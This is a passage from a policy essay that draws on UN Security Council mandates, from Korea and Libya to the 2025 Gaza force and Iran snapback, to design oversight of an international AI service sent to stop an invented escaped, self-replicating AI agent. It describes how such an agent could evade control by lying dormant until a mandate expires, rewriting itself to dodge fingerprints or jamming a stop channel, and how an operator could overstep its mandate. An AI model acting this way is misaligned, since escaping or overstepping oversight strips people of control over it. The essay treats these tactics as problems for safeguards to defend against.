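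Levin (2024), in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*, explains how the plan stalled. In 1947 the Committee agreed on 25 of 41 draft articles but split over who should contribute what. The Soviet Union wanted contributions equal in strength and composition, because it feared that unequal ones would favour its Western rivals. The other four wanted "comparable" contributions, with each state supplying what it could best provide. The five also disagreed about stationing the forces at bases abroad.

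No state has ever signed an Article 43 agreement. According to a United Nations survey of Charter practice, the articles on command have also had little effect because they presuppose such agreements. The Military Staff Committee still meets (33 times in 2023), but it has never helped the Council command any force.

The founders of an AI body would face the same argument. If every member had to supply an equally capable AI service, very few states could contribute. If some supplied the systems and others supplied computing power, technicians or server access, the few states with the best systems would dominate.

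Levin points out that the Council could open talks on Article 43 agreements by a procedural vote, which no permanent member can veto. Nine members could perhaps start talks on standby AI services in the same way. Using the services would still require a substantive vote.

The Council has no forces of its own, so it invites willing states to act. Levin counts three enforcement wars fought this way: Korea, Kuwait and Libya. Peacekeeping also relies on states that volunteer troops. In July 2024, none of the seven largest contributors had a seat on the Council, so they had no vote on what their soldiers were to do.

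### Korea in 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. Two days later, the Council recommended that members help South Korea repel the attack and restore peace in the area. The Soviet Union was not there to veto the recommendation because it had been boycotting the Council since January over the fact that Taiwan's government still held China's seat.

On 7 July the Council adopted *Security Council resolution 84 (1950)*, which recommended that members place their forces under a "unified command under the United States". The Council let the American government choose the commander and allowed the force to fly the UN flag. Seven of the eleven members voted in favour, the minimum required, and three abstained. The Council's voting record lists the Soviet Union as not voting. In the resolution, the Council asked the United States for reports only "as appropriate" and set no end date.

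President Truman appointed General Douglas MacArthur, who took his orders from Washington and later told the US Senate that his connection with the UN was largely nominal. His forces had driven the North Koreans out of the South by early October. MacArthur's troops then crossed into North Korea, with loosely worded support from the General Assembly, and tried to unite the country. China sent in its army, and the war lasted until July 1953.

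The Council could do nothing about this change of aim. The Soviet delegate had returned on 1 August, and from then on either the Soviet Union or the United States could block any new instructions.

The UN Command in Korea still exists. In 1994 Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali told North Korea that only the United States, and no UN body, could dissolve it, because the Council had merely recommended its creation and had put it under American authority.

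### From protecting civilians to removing a government

By March 2011 the forces of Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, were advancing on Benghazi, the centre of a revolt against him. On 17 March the Council adopted resolution 1973 with ten votes in favour, while Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. States that notified the Secretary-General could take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but could not send an occupation force.

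Air strikes began two days later and stopped the advance on Benghazi. NATO soon took command, and the campaign lasted another seven months. NATO aircraft attacked government forces across the country as the rebels advanced, and France dropped weapons to rebels in the western mountains. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. On 20 October NATO aircraft struck his convoy as he fled, and rebels caught and killed him.

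The coalition had arguments based on the resolution's text. The authorization to protect civilians applied, in words that Levin quotes, "notwithstanding paragraph 9 of resolution 1970", the arms embargo on Libya. American and British officials took this to mean that they could arm the rebels in some circumstances. The coalition also had a practical reason to go further, because as long as Gaddafi's army was shelling cities such as Misrata, defeating it was arguably the only lasting way to protect the people in them.

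But the states that abstained had not agreed to a change of government, and Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution that authorized one. In 2016 the Foreign Affairs Committee of the British House of Commons concluded that a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into an opportunistic policy of regime change.

Russia and China have cited Libya ever since. On 4 October 2011 they vetoed a draft resolution that condemned the Syrian government's violence against protesters and mentioned sanctions only indirectly. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said the Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya.

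This explanation is convenient for Russia, which sold arms to Syria, had a naval base there, and would quite possibly have protected its ally anyway. Brazil, India and South Africa had much less at stake, and abstained on the same draft. South Africa had voted for resolution 1973 and later complained that NATO had abused it. In November 2011, Brazil proposed that the Council monitor how states carry out such mandates. The damage to trust therefore seems real, even if it doesn't explain all of Russia's vetoes.

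An AI operator that went beyond its mandate could do similar damage. If the company in the invented case deleted the rogue agent and then used its access to remove pirated software or copy a rival's files, governments would be much less willing to admit another AI service, however dangerous the next rogue agent was.

### The authorization that revived

In 2003 the British and American governments argued that permission to use force, which the Council had given in 1990 in order to free Kuwait, allowed them to invade Iraq twelve years later. Britain's Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, set out the reasoning for Parliament on 17 March, in roughly these steps:

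1. Resolution 678 of November 1990 authorized force to get Iraq out of Kuwait, and also to restore peace and security in the area.
2. Resolution 687 of April 1991 set the terms of the ceasefire, including disarmament. It suspended the authority to use force but did not end it.
3. A serious enough breach of those terms, known as a material breach, would revive the authority.
4. In resolution 1441 of November 2002 the Council found Iraq in material breach and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq did not take it, so the authority was back in force.

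The third step is the weakest. The Council had set the terms of the ceasefire in resolution 687, so it is hard to see why two of its members could decide on their own that the ceasefire was over. At the end of that resolution, the Council also reserved for itself any further steps needed to carry it out. When the Council adopted resolution 1441, the American and British ambassadors assured the other members that the text contained no automatic trigger for war.

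Goldsmith had been more cautious in private ten days earlier, when he advised the prime minister, Tony Blair, that there was a reasonable case for revival but that a further resolution would be the safest legal course. Most international lawyers rejected the revival argument.

Governments could argue that resolution 678 still authorized force years later only because it had a broad purpose and no end date. A mandate to "restore the security of computer networks" would have the same defect. Years after the Council had dealt with one escaped agent, an operator's government could point to a new agent, perhaps from the same developer, and claim that the old permission covered it.

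### The reverse veto

Ending a measure takes a decision of the Security Council, just as starting one does. If a measure has no end date, any permanent member can keep it going by vetoing a resolution to stop it. The law professor David Caron called this problem the "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993).

The Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, with no end date. In the following years France, Russia and China pressed for relief as ordinary Iraqis went short of food and medicine. But the sanctions could not end without American and British agreement, and they lasted until May 2003, after the invasion. The Council's authorization to use force in Libya also had no end date. The Council ended it on 31 October 2011, once the states doing the bombing had achieved their aims.

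The usual remedy is a time limit, after which a measure lapses unless the Council renews it. A permanent member that supports the measure then cannot keep it in force on its own. The Council began setting time limits on sanctions in 2000, starting with a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea.

The invented voting model from earlier can roughly illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of a time limit. Suppose again that each of five veto holders independently supports a justified measure with probability 0.9 and an unjustified one with probability 0.2, and that anyone who doesn't support a measure votes to end it. All five must agree to stop an open-ended measure or to extend one past its end date.

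| When the question comes up | Open-ended measure continues | Measure with an end date continues |
|---|---|---|
| The measure is still justified | Almost 100% | 59% |
| The measure is no longer justified | 67% | 0.03% |

A time limit almost removes the risk that a measure will outlast its purpose, but two times in five it also ends a measure that is still needed. For example, Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate for the team that investigated chemical attacks in Syria.

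How long a mandate should last depends on how much harm a lapse would do. Permission to enter other people's machines should expire quickly, because the Council can grant it again and because unused access is dangerous in itself. A body that investigates AI incidents needs a much longer term, or a permanent one. Sponsors could also draft a mandate to lapse as soon as nine members ask for that, so that no permanent member could use its veto to keep the mandate in force.

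### The force for Gaza

The Council's practice of delegation has changed considerably since Korea. Its most recent large delegation is resolution 2803 on Gaza, which the United States drafted and the Council adopted on 17 November 2025 by thirteen votes to none. Middle East Eye's *Full text of the US resolution for Gaza* (2025) sets out the terms.

The Council endorsed President Trump's plan to end the war in Gaza and welcomed a Board of Peace, chaired by Trump, as a transitional administration for the territory. It authorized the Board and states working with it to set up an International Stabilization Force, which could use "all necessary measures". The force's tasks include disarming armed groups, protecting civilians, helping secure the borders and training a Palestinian police force. It can also take on "such additional tasks as may be necessary" to support the plan. The force's command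 must be acceptable to the Board, which gives the force strategic guidance. The force is funded by voluntary contributions.

The authority runs until 31 December 2027, and the Board must report to the Council in writing every six months. Both terms improve on resolution 84. But the Board reports on its own work, and the phrase about additional tasks leaves the authority's scope open-ended.

China and Russia abstained, and the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025) records their complaints. China called the text "vague and unclear" about how the Board and the force would work and who would belong to them, and objected that the UN had hardly any role. Russia warned that the power to enforce peace could turn the force into a party to the conflict, and that no country likely to send troops had agreed to this.

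In the first year the force did not enter Gaza. The Board of Peace began work in early 2026, and an American general took command of the force. In its first report, in May, the Board named Hamas's refusal to disarm as the main obstacle. That month its envoy, Nickolay Mladenov, told the Council that the ceasefire was "far from perfect", according to the United Nations' *Ceasefire, ‘Far from Perfect’, Remains Basis for Gaza Recovery* (2026).

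Israel's cabinet approved the deployment of the Gaza peace force in July but soon suspended its decision, as Ravid (2026) reports in *Under pressure from U.S., Israel approves Gaza peace force deployment*. The Board had agreed a fifteen-point disarmament plan with Hamas without a Council vote. An Israeli official said the plan contradicted secret understandings between Israel and the United States, which the Council had not voted on either.

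The Board's second report, in November, was harsher and accused both Israel and Hamas of breaking their commitments (Cornwell, 2026, *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas*). Lee and Amiri (2026), in *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza*, add that Israel was still keeping out the Palestinian committee the Board had created to govern the territory. A body that reports on its own mission can evidently be frank, at least about failures by others.

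On 29 November 2026 Israel finally approved an "initial pilot" of the force, on narrower terms than the Council's (Reuters, *Israel approves limited International Stabilization Force mission to enter Gaza* (2026)). Ravid reports that a spokesperson for the Israeli prime minister said the force's only mission would be to disarm Hamas. Israel also signed an agreement on the force's legal status (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel has only partly met Gaza commitments*). The first troops are to come from Morocco and Uganda, but Israel has not said when they may enter (Lee and Magdy, *Board of Peace officials are briefing Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (2026)). Under the Board's plan with Hamas, disarmament starts only after a two-week ceasefire, which Israel has so far refused.

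Almost half of the authorized period had passed before Israel approved even a trial run. Israel narrowed the Council's mandate in Gaza through its control of the border, whereas the states with the aircraft had widened the mandate in Libya. A government or cloud company that controls access to the servers could likewise decide which parts of a mandate an AI operator can carry out.

### Terms for an AI operator

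A body that authorized an AI service to act would depend on the service's operator even more than the Council depends on armies. Only a few companies could supply a capable enough system. The company operating it could change the system's behaviour overnight with an update, and would hold the logs of what the system had done. Journalists and local people can see a battalion sent to Gaza, but hardly anyone outside the company could see what an AI service did inside a server.

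The Council's past mandates leave most of these matters open.

| Mandate | Stated purpose | End date | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Repel the attack and restore peace in the area | None | From the United States, "as appropriate" |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Free Kuwait and restore peace in the area | None | From the states taking part, regularly |
| Libya, 2011 | Protect civilians | None | From the states taking part, at once, through the Secretary-General |
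| Gaza, 2025 | Disarm armed groups, protect civilians and other tasks | 31 December 2027 | From the Board of Peace, every six months |

All four state a purpose and leave the means to whoever acts. That is sensible in a war, where nobody can plan for everything. With software, the Council could specify the permitted acts much more precisely, and the service could enforce some of the limits automatically.

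The mandate would have to define its target. The easy way is to use a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a program's exact contents, but this matches only identical copies, so an agent could escape by rewriting a few lines of itself. A definition based on behaviour, such as "software that copies itself to rented servers without permission", would catch altered copies but might also catch a hospital's backup program. As one compromise, an independent technical body could certify a test for recognizing the agent and approve changes to the test within the hour. The operator could then follow the agent to new machines without being allowed to decide for itself what counted as the agent.

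An authorization should list every effect it permits and rule out all others. In the invented case, the service could pause a copy of the program, save an image of the disk, delete the program and close the hole the program had used to enter. It could not read other customers' files beyond what identification required, leave anything of its own behind, or collect evidence for E's intelligence agencies. Adding the phrase "all necessary measures" or "additional tasks" would undo these limits by permitting actions that are not on the list.

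The mandate should also name the version of the service. Otherwise governments might authorize a system that the company had changed since their experts tested it. But the agent may adapt, and a fixed version would soon fail against it. The technical body could test each update before the operator used it, though a one-hour test would miss many problems.

If the service needs an hour for the job, permission should last for days rather than months. But an agent able to read the news could learn the expiry date, lie dormant until then and start again the next day. The Council could keep the date secret, but secret mandates would alarm governments more than the agent would. It would be better to separate searching from acting, so that cloud companies could keep looking for dormant copies on their own machines after the foreign service had lost its permission to enter.

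Reports every six months would be too infrequent to oversee an operation that takes an hour. Independent investigators would need the logs as soon as the service wrote them. The operator could send them each entry immediately, with a fingerprint of the previous entry, so that they could detect any later changes. This would not show whether the service had recorded everything, so investigators would also have to compare the operator's logs with those of the cloud companies whose servers the operator had entered.

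Somebody other than the operator must be able to switch the service off. A stop command works only if it arrives and the service obeys it. A safer design makes the service depend on a permission that expires every few minutes, so that it stops by itself unless the authorizing body renews the permission. The engineers would have to make sure that stopping doesn't leave a server half repaired. The rogue agent could also halt the service by jamming the channel that carries the permissions. A longer interval makes jamming harder but leaves a faulty service running for longer. Fifteen minutes might be a fair choice for deleting programs, but it is much too long for anything that could damage a power grid.

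### Sharing the keys

All these terms would still rely on the operator's good faith unless other parties had some physical or technical control over the system. From 1959 to 1963, for example, Britain hosted sixty American Thor nuclear missiles that each needed two keys. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could use a missile alone.

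Cryptography allows the same arrangement with any number of parties. The computer scientist Adi Shamir showed how in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any three of five parties should be able to recover it. Choose a curve that has the value 7 at zero, such as

f(x) = 7 + 2x + x²

and give each party one point on it. The first three get f(1) = 10, f(2) = 15 and f(3) = 22. Only one curve of this type passes through three given points, so these parties can work out its value at zero: 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two points are not enough, because for any possible secret some curve passes through both. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two parties learn nothing at all about the secret.

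A related method, the threshold signature, suits an AI service better. Each party uses its share of the key to produce part of a digital signature, and the service acts only on commands that carry a complete signature. The parties never assemble the key, so nobody can keep a copy to use later. If permissions lapse every fifteen minutes, the parties must sign again each time.

The main choice is how many shares to require. The table assumes five key holders, each with an independent 95% chance of being reached within the hour.

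| Shares required | Who can block the action | Shares a thief must steal | Chance of reaching enough holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | Any one holder | Five | 77% |
| Four of five | Any two together | Four | 98% |
| Three of five | Any three together | Three | 99.9% |

If the permanent members held the keys and all five had to sign, each would have a veto stricter than the one in the Charter, because abstaining would have the same effect as voting no. The Council could act on Kuwait, Libya and Gaza because reluctant permanent members abstained. An official who was asleep, or a government that had lost its key, would also block the action.

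Requiring four of the five holders to sign looks better here, as it did in the voting model. It also removes the reverse veto, because any two holders can end the operation by declining to sign the next permission, so no single holder can keep it going. But the great powers would have to give up their individual vetoes, and cryptography gives them no new reason to do so.

Another limit of shared keys is that they control only one copy of the system. The company that built the service has its weights and can probably run another copy without the lock, as can a government that orders the company to hand over the weights. Special chips could store the weights in encrypted form and run them only with a valid signature, but the developer would still have had an unencrypted copy during training. Britain and the United States could trust the shared-key arrangement for Thor missiles partly because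 neither could quickly build another missile.

Before signing, each key holder would also need evidence from a source other than the company, such as its own experts or at least the technical body's report.

Keys could improve on the Council's veto if each applied only to a particular territory. Suppose each of the four states' governments held the key for servers in its own territory. A could then refuse to let the service into servers in A, but it could not protect copies of the agent in C and D, whereas a veto lets it do both. The drawbacks are that C and D would regain a right to refuse that they gave up when they joined the UN, and that any copy left running in A could rent new servers and spread again.

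## Acting before a vote or without one

Article 28 of the Charter requires every member of the Security Council to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, so the Council can meet at any hour. Reaching a decision takes longer than meeting, because the fifteen representatives need instructions from their governments and a text that enough of them can accept.

### How fast the Council decides

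On 12 September 2001, one day after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council unanimously condemned them and recognized the right of self-defence. It has occasionally acted faster, but its fastest decisions have required little action.

| Crisis | What the Council decided | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's invasion of the South, 1950 | A demand to withdraw | Same day |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Condemnation and a finding of a threat | 1 day |
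| The same attacks | Orders to all states on terrorist financing | 17 days |
| Libyan uprising, 2011 | Permission to use force | 30 days |
| Genocide in Rwanda, 1994 | Permission to send 5,500 troops | About 40 days |
| Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, 1990 | Permission to use force | 119 days |

The Council can also make mistakes when it acts quickly. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Within hours, the Council unanimously adopted a resolution that blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, at the Spanish government's insistence. The bombers were in fact Islamist extremists.

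An escaped AI agent would spread more slowly than an ordinary computer worm because it has to copy a large model. A terabyte of model weights takes about two hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection and thirteen minutes over a ten-gigabit one. If each copy in the invented case makes one new copy every three hours, four copies become about a thousand in a day and 260,000 in two, unless the agent runs out of money or servers first. If the Council acted as quickly as it did in September 2001, it would have condemned the agent by the time there were a thousand copies.

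In May 2017 the WannaCry worm reached some 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. A British researcher stopped most of its spread on the first afternoon by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran. He didn't need permission because anyone could register the address. Defenders can't count on such luck, so it matters what governments can do when the Council is too slow or a veto blocks its decision.

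### Going to the General Assembly

In November 1950, after the Soviet delegate had returned to the Council and was blocking decisions on Korea, the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. It lets the Assembly take up an apparent threat and recommend collective measures when disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting. These measures can include armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any nine members of the Council, or a majority of all UN members, can call an emergency session at 24 hours' notice. The Council's vote to call a session is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

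The procedure worked best in the Suez crisis of 1956. Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October, and Britain and France joined the attack and vetoed the Council's response. The Council passed the matter to the Assembly on 31 October. By 5 November the Assembly had called for a ceasefire and created the first UN peacekeeping force, which Egypt agreed to admit. American financial pressure on Britain probably did more than the Assembly's votes to end the fighting. In March 2022, five days after Russia vetoed a draft Council resolution on Ukraine, the Assembly deplored the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but the invasion continued.

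The Assembly can only recommend action. The International Court of Justice held in a 1962 opinion that only the Council can order coercive action, and lawyers still argue over whether an Assembly recommendation can make an otherwise illegal use of force lawful. In the invented case, a two-thirds vote could give the governments of C and D political cover for admitting the foreign AI service, but the Assembly could not overrule either government if it refused.

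Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to debate every veto within ten working days, after which its president sends the Council a summary. Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the UN's expert panel on Iran on 17 September 2026, and the Assembly met on 1 October, the last day allowed. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, conceded that the debates "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", Global Issues reports.

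Members vetoed more proposals in 2023 and 2024 than in the year the rule began, so embarrassment seems to be a weak deterrent. For AI, the rule would be more useful as a source of information, because a government that used its veto to shield its developer would have to give some public account of an incident it would rather not discuss.

### Promises not to veto

In 2013 Laurent Fabius, then France's foreign minister, proposed that the permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. At least fifty states would have to request this, and the Secretary-General would decide whether the crimes were grave enough. France and Mexico turned the idea into a declaration in 2015, and more than 100 states have supported it. Also in 2015, a group of smaller states drew up a code of conduct whose signatories promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or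 end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 120 states have signed it, including France and the United Kingdom.

China, Russia and the United States, the only permanent members to have cast a veto since 1989, have not signed the code. Fabius's proposal also exempted cases involving a permanent member's vital national interests. A similar promise about escaped AI agents would probably include the same exception, and a government could easily claim that its leading AI developer was a vital interest.

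The French proposal's procedure for deciding which cases qualify is more useful than its promise not to use the veto. Someone other than the permanent members would make that decision, and an independent technical body could make it in a case involving an AI agent more quickly than the Secretary-General could in a case of genocide.

### Acting anyway in Kosovo

In 1998 Serbian forces drove several hundred thousand people from their homes in Kosovo, a province with an ethnic Albanian majority. The Council found a threat to peace in the region, but Russia and China made clear that they would veto any use of force. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 without the Council's permission. Two days later Russia proposed a resolution demanding that NATO stop, and the Council rejected it by twelve votes to three.

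The bombing lasted 78 days and killed about 500 civilians. Yugoslav forces expelled some 850,000 Kosovo Albanians during the campaign, and nearly all of them returned after Serbia gave in. In 2000 an independent commission, set up by the Swedish government and chaired by Richard Goldstone and Carl Tham, judged the campaign "illegal but legitimate". The commission considered it illegal because the Council had not approved it, and legitimate because diplomatic options had run out and the war freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression.

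The commission wanted to narrow this gap with agreed principles for such cases, but states never adopted its version. Russia cited Kosovo when it annexed Crimea in 2014, though the facts gave it a far weaker case. This is the usual problem with acting first and asking for forgiveness later, because the next government to do so will decide for itself whether its action is justified.

Deleting a program from rented servers in C without permission would be much easier to excuse than 78 days of bombing, so it would happen more often. The commission could judge the Kosovo war because it was fought in public view, but other governments might learn of a deletion only from a log that the operator had chosen to publish.

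### Self-defence on someone else's territory

Article 51 permits self-defence only if an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, relying on the *Caroline* case. In 1837, British forces crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Governments have not accepted a looser standard. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Council unanimously condemned the strike.

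A rogue AI, like the rebels on the *Caroline*, would be operating from a country that had not sent it. Some governments claim that a victim may use force there if the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop the attacks. The United States used this argument in September 2014 to justify its strikes on Islamic State in Syria. In *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?* (2016), Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks counted about ten states that had explicitly endorsed the test. Mexico and Brazil are among those that reject it, partly because the state that wants to use force also decides whether the host has failed. The International Court of Justice has not accepted the test. In 2005 it rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence against rebels based in Congo, because Congo was not responsible for their attacks.

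The test would not help in the invented case. On any common reading, an armed attack involves deaths, injuries or serious destruction, so stealing money and server time would not qualify. Self-defence would be allowed only after the agent had done something like shut down a hospital network, and by then there might be too many copies of it to find.

The plea of necessity, another rule of international law, fits somewhat better. It can excuse an otherwise illegal act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. It does not require an armed attack. But here too, the acting state judges its own case, and it would probably find it much easier to call C unable than to call A, a nuclear power, unwilling.

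### Reversing the default on Iran

If Council members cannot agree, normally nobody gets permission to act. Under a few agreements, a measure instead goes ahead at a fixed time unless a vote stops it.

In July 2015 the Council endorsed a deal under which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The negotiators' answer, known as "snapback", is in resolution 2231, which the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) prints in full:

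1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. Within 30 days the Council must vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, the old sanctions apply again at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

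Any permanent member can therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the draft. The negotiators deliberately used the reverse veto, which is usually a defect of open-ended measures.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process on 28 August 2025. South Korea, which held the presidency, introduced the required draft on 8 September (Security Council Report, 2025). Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it on 19 September (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). It fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions for six months also won four votes (Reuters, *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails*, 2025). The sanctions came back on 28 September.

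As a legal device, snapback did what its drafters intended, but China and Russia do not accept the result. They argue that the three European states had no right to start the process and that all the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025, when resolution 2231 was due to expire. The Europeans and most other Council members reply that a valid snapback cancelled that expiry. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) shows how the dispute has affected the revived sanctions committee, which decides by consensus. In its first nine months, the committee held no meetings. It received thirteen requests to exempt frozen assets and objected to none, but each time China and Russia wrote that they did not consider themselves bound. Apparently because of their opposition, the committee approved neither an American update to the sanctions list nor the eight experts whom UN officials had proposed for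 its monitoring panel.

The committee has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* points out, so it still exists. The panel's mandate had to be renewed each year, and the vetoes of September 2026 ended it before any expert had taken up a post. After the vote, the United States gave up on the panel and focused on finding the committee a chair and updating the list, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

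Snapback thus restored every rule that needed no further decision, but almost none of the measures that required one. The World Trade Organization had a similar problem. Since 1995 its members have had to adopt a ruling in a trade dispute unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. But appointing appeal judges still required consensus. The United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear appeals. Since then, a losing state has been able to stall a ruling by appealing it.

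The wording of the trigger also matters. In 2020 the United States tried to start snapback two years after leaving the deal. It argued that resolution 2231 named it as a participant and so gave it "a fixed right" that leaving did not affect (United Nations (2020)). Nearly all the other Council members disagreed, and the Council's president took no action.

Snapback also reduced Iran's cooperation. Iran had declared in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop honouring the deal, and in 2025 it moved to suspend a new inspection agreement. By October 2026 the IAEA could not verify the amount or location of Iran's enriched uranium, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). Snapback is only part of the reason, because American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 had already disrupted inspections.

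Thirty days is far too slow for dealing with an escaped agent, but a reversed default can have a shorter deadline. Resolution 2231 contained a second reversed default, for sales of nuclear equipment to Iran. Once a joint commission of the deal's participants had recommended a sale, the sale went ahead unless the Council voted to reject it within five working days.

### Inspections on demand

The shortest deadline of this kind is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. Under *Article IX*, the 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it. To do so, three-quarters of all Council members, or 31, must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in the decision. The host may get only 12 hours' notice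 before the team lands, although it can then negotiate over access to the site for up to 108 hours more.

Negotiators of the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests chose the opposite rule. Under the treaty text (CTBTO, 2023), at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members would have to approve an inspection within 96 hours. The 30-vote threshold was a compromise between the United States, which wanted a simple majority, and China, which wanted two-thirds. The treaty is still not in force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including China and the United States, have not ratified it.

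The difference is greatest when many governments abstain. Suppose a third of each council favours an inspection, a third opposes it and a third abstains. The inspection goes ahead under the chemical treaty, because only about 14 members vote to stop it, but fails under the test-ban treaty, because only 17 vote for it.

The test-ban treaty nevertheless changes its default once inspectors are on the ground. They report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes to end it. Drilling requires majority approval. This is more sensible than one rule for everything, because a group that has already justified an inspection doesn't have to justify it again, while a more intrusive step gets its own vote.

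The chemical weapons organization (OPCW) confirms in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The threat of one may deter cheating, but nobody can observe that. It is at least as likely that states hold back because a formal accusation might reveal their intelligence sources, invite a counter-accusation, or clear a guilty state if inspectors find nothing. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. Instead, they launched air strikes within a week.

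The OPCW has sent teams to Syria, Britain, Ukraine and elsewhere under other arrangements, which avoid the accusation that comes with a challenge inspection. It warns that it might struggle to get a challenge team into a country quickly. By May 2025, 51 states had not told it where inspectors should enter, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. Cloud companies would need to make similar preparations for an AI inspection, such as a working login for investigators and an on-call engineer who knows what the login is for.

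An unused right to inspect is still probably better than none. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five arms control arrangements for lessons about AI. One of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no formal inspections and failed to detect a large secret Soviet programme, which defectors exposed. The United States later rejected a plan to add verification, citing proprietary information, and AI developers would surely raise the same objection.

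### A standing authority for the escaped agent

A standing authority is permission given in advance to act when stated conditions are met, without a new vote. The Council could create one for AI under Chapter VII. The permanent members would have to agree to it, but they would vote before knowing whose AI agent would escape. Russia and China accepted the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in 2015 under similar uncertainty. After snapback was used in 2025, both would be warier of another automatic procedure, and the United States might refuse outright.

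After the Council authorizes force, someone still has to decide when to use it, and the Council's experience in Bosnia shows how that decision can come too late. From 1993 the Council allowed NATO aircraft to support peacekeepers in the "safe areas", but both NATO and the UN had to approve each strike. As Bosnian Serb forces closed in on Srebrenica in July 1995, Dutch peacekeepers asked repeatedly for air support, but UN commanders hesitated. Aircraft finally dropped bombs on 11 July, the day the town fell.

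For AI, the trigger should therefore depend on facts as far as possible. The agent's developer, or any government that found the agent on its territory, could report it to an independent technical body. A timetable would start once two separate teams had certified that the agent was copying itself onto machines without the owners' permission, that whoever was responsible had failed to stop it within two hours, and that copies were running in at least two states.

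| Step | Earliest start | What would stop it | When permission lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies keep their records and pause copies on their own machines | On certification | Objections from nine of the Council's fifteen members | After three days |
| The foreign AI service pauses any copies still running | Six hours later | Nine objections | After three days |
| The service saves and then deletes the copies | 24 hours after certification | Five objections | After seven days |
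| Anyone damages hardware or cuts off power | After an ordinary Council vote | A veto | On a date the Council sets |

More drastic steps take fewer objections to stop, and the most dangerous steps still follow the Charter's rule. Each government has six hours to deal with the agent on its own before a foreign service enters, and A and B would surely demand that time. They could also object to deletion, but blocking it would take objections from three other members as well.

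If certification takes two hours, the service can start pausing copies eight hours after the first report. If the number of copies doubles every three hours, the original four will have become about 25 by then. If the service waited a full day for the Council, there would be about 1,000.

The timetable also needs the detailed mandate terms on what an operator may do inside a server. Afterwards, the technical body would publish its evidence within a month, owners could claim compensation, and the General Assembly would hold a debate like the one it now holds after a veto.

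### False alarms, abuse and refusal

Real escapes would be rare, so even a good test would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the technical body examines 1,000 reports a year, of which five concern a real rogue agent. A team that recognizes 95% of real cases and wrongly certifies 2% of harmless ones would certify about 25 programs, 20 of them harmless. If two teams must agree and their mistakes are independent, they would certify about five programs, fewer than one in ten of them harmless, but would miss one real case in ten. Much of the improvement would disappear if both teams relied on the same company's logs.

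Pausing a harmless program can do serious damage too. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The update was defensive software, and it went to all those machines almost at once. An AI service should pause a few copies of a program first and check the effects before continuing, and hospitals and power companies should be able to stop a pause with a phone call. An agent could try to hide on the machines spared this way, so someone would have to examine each of them by hand.

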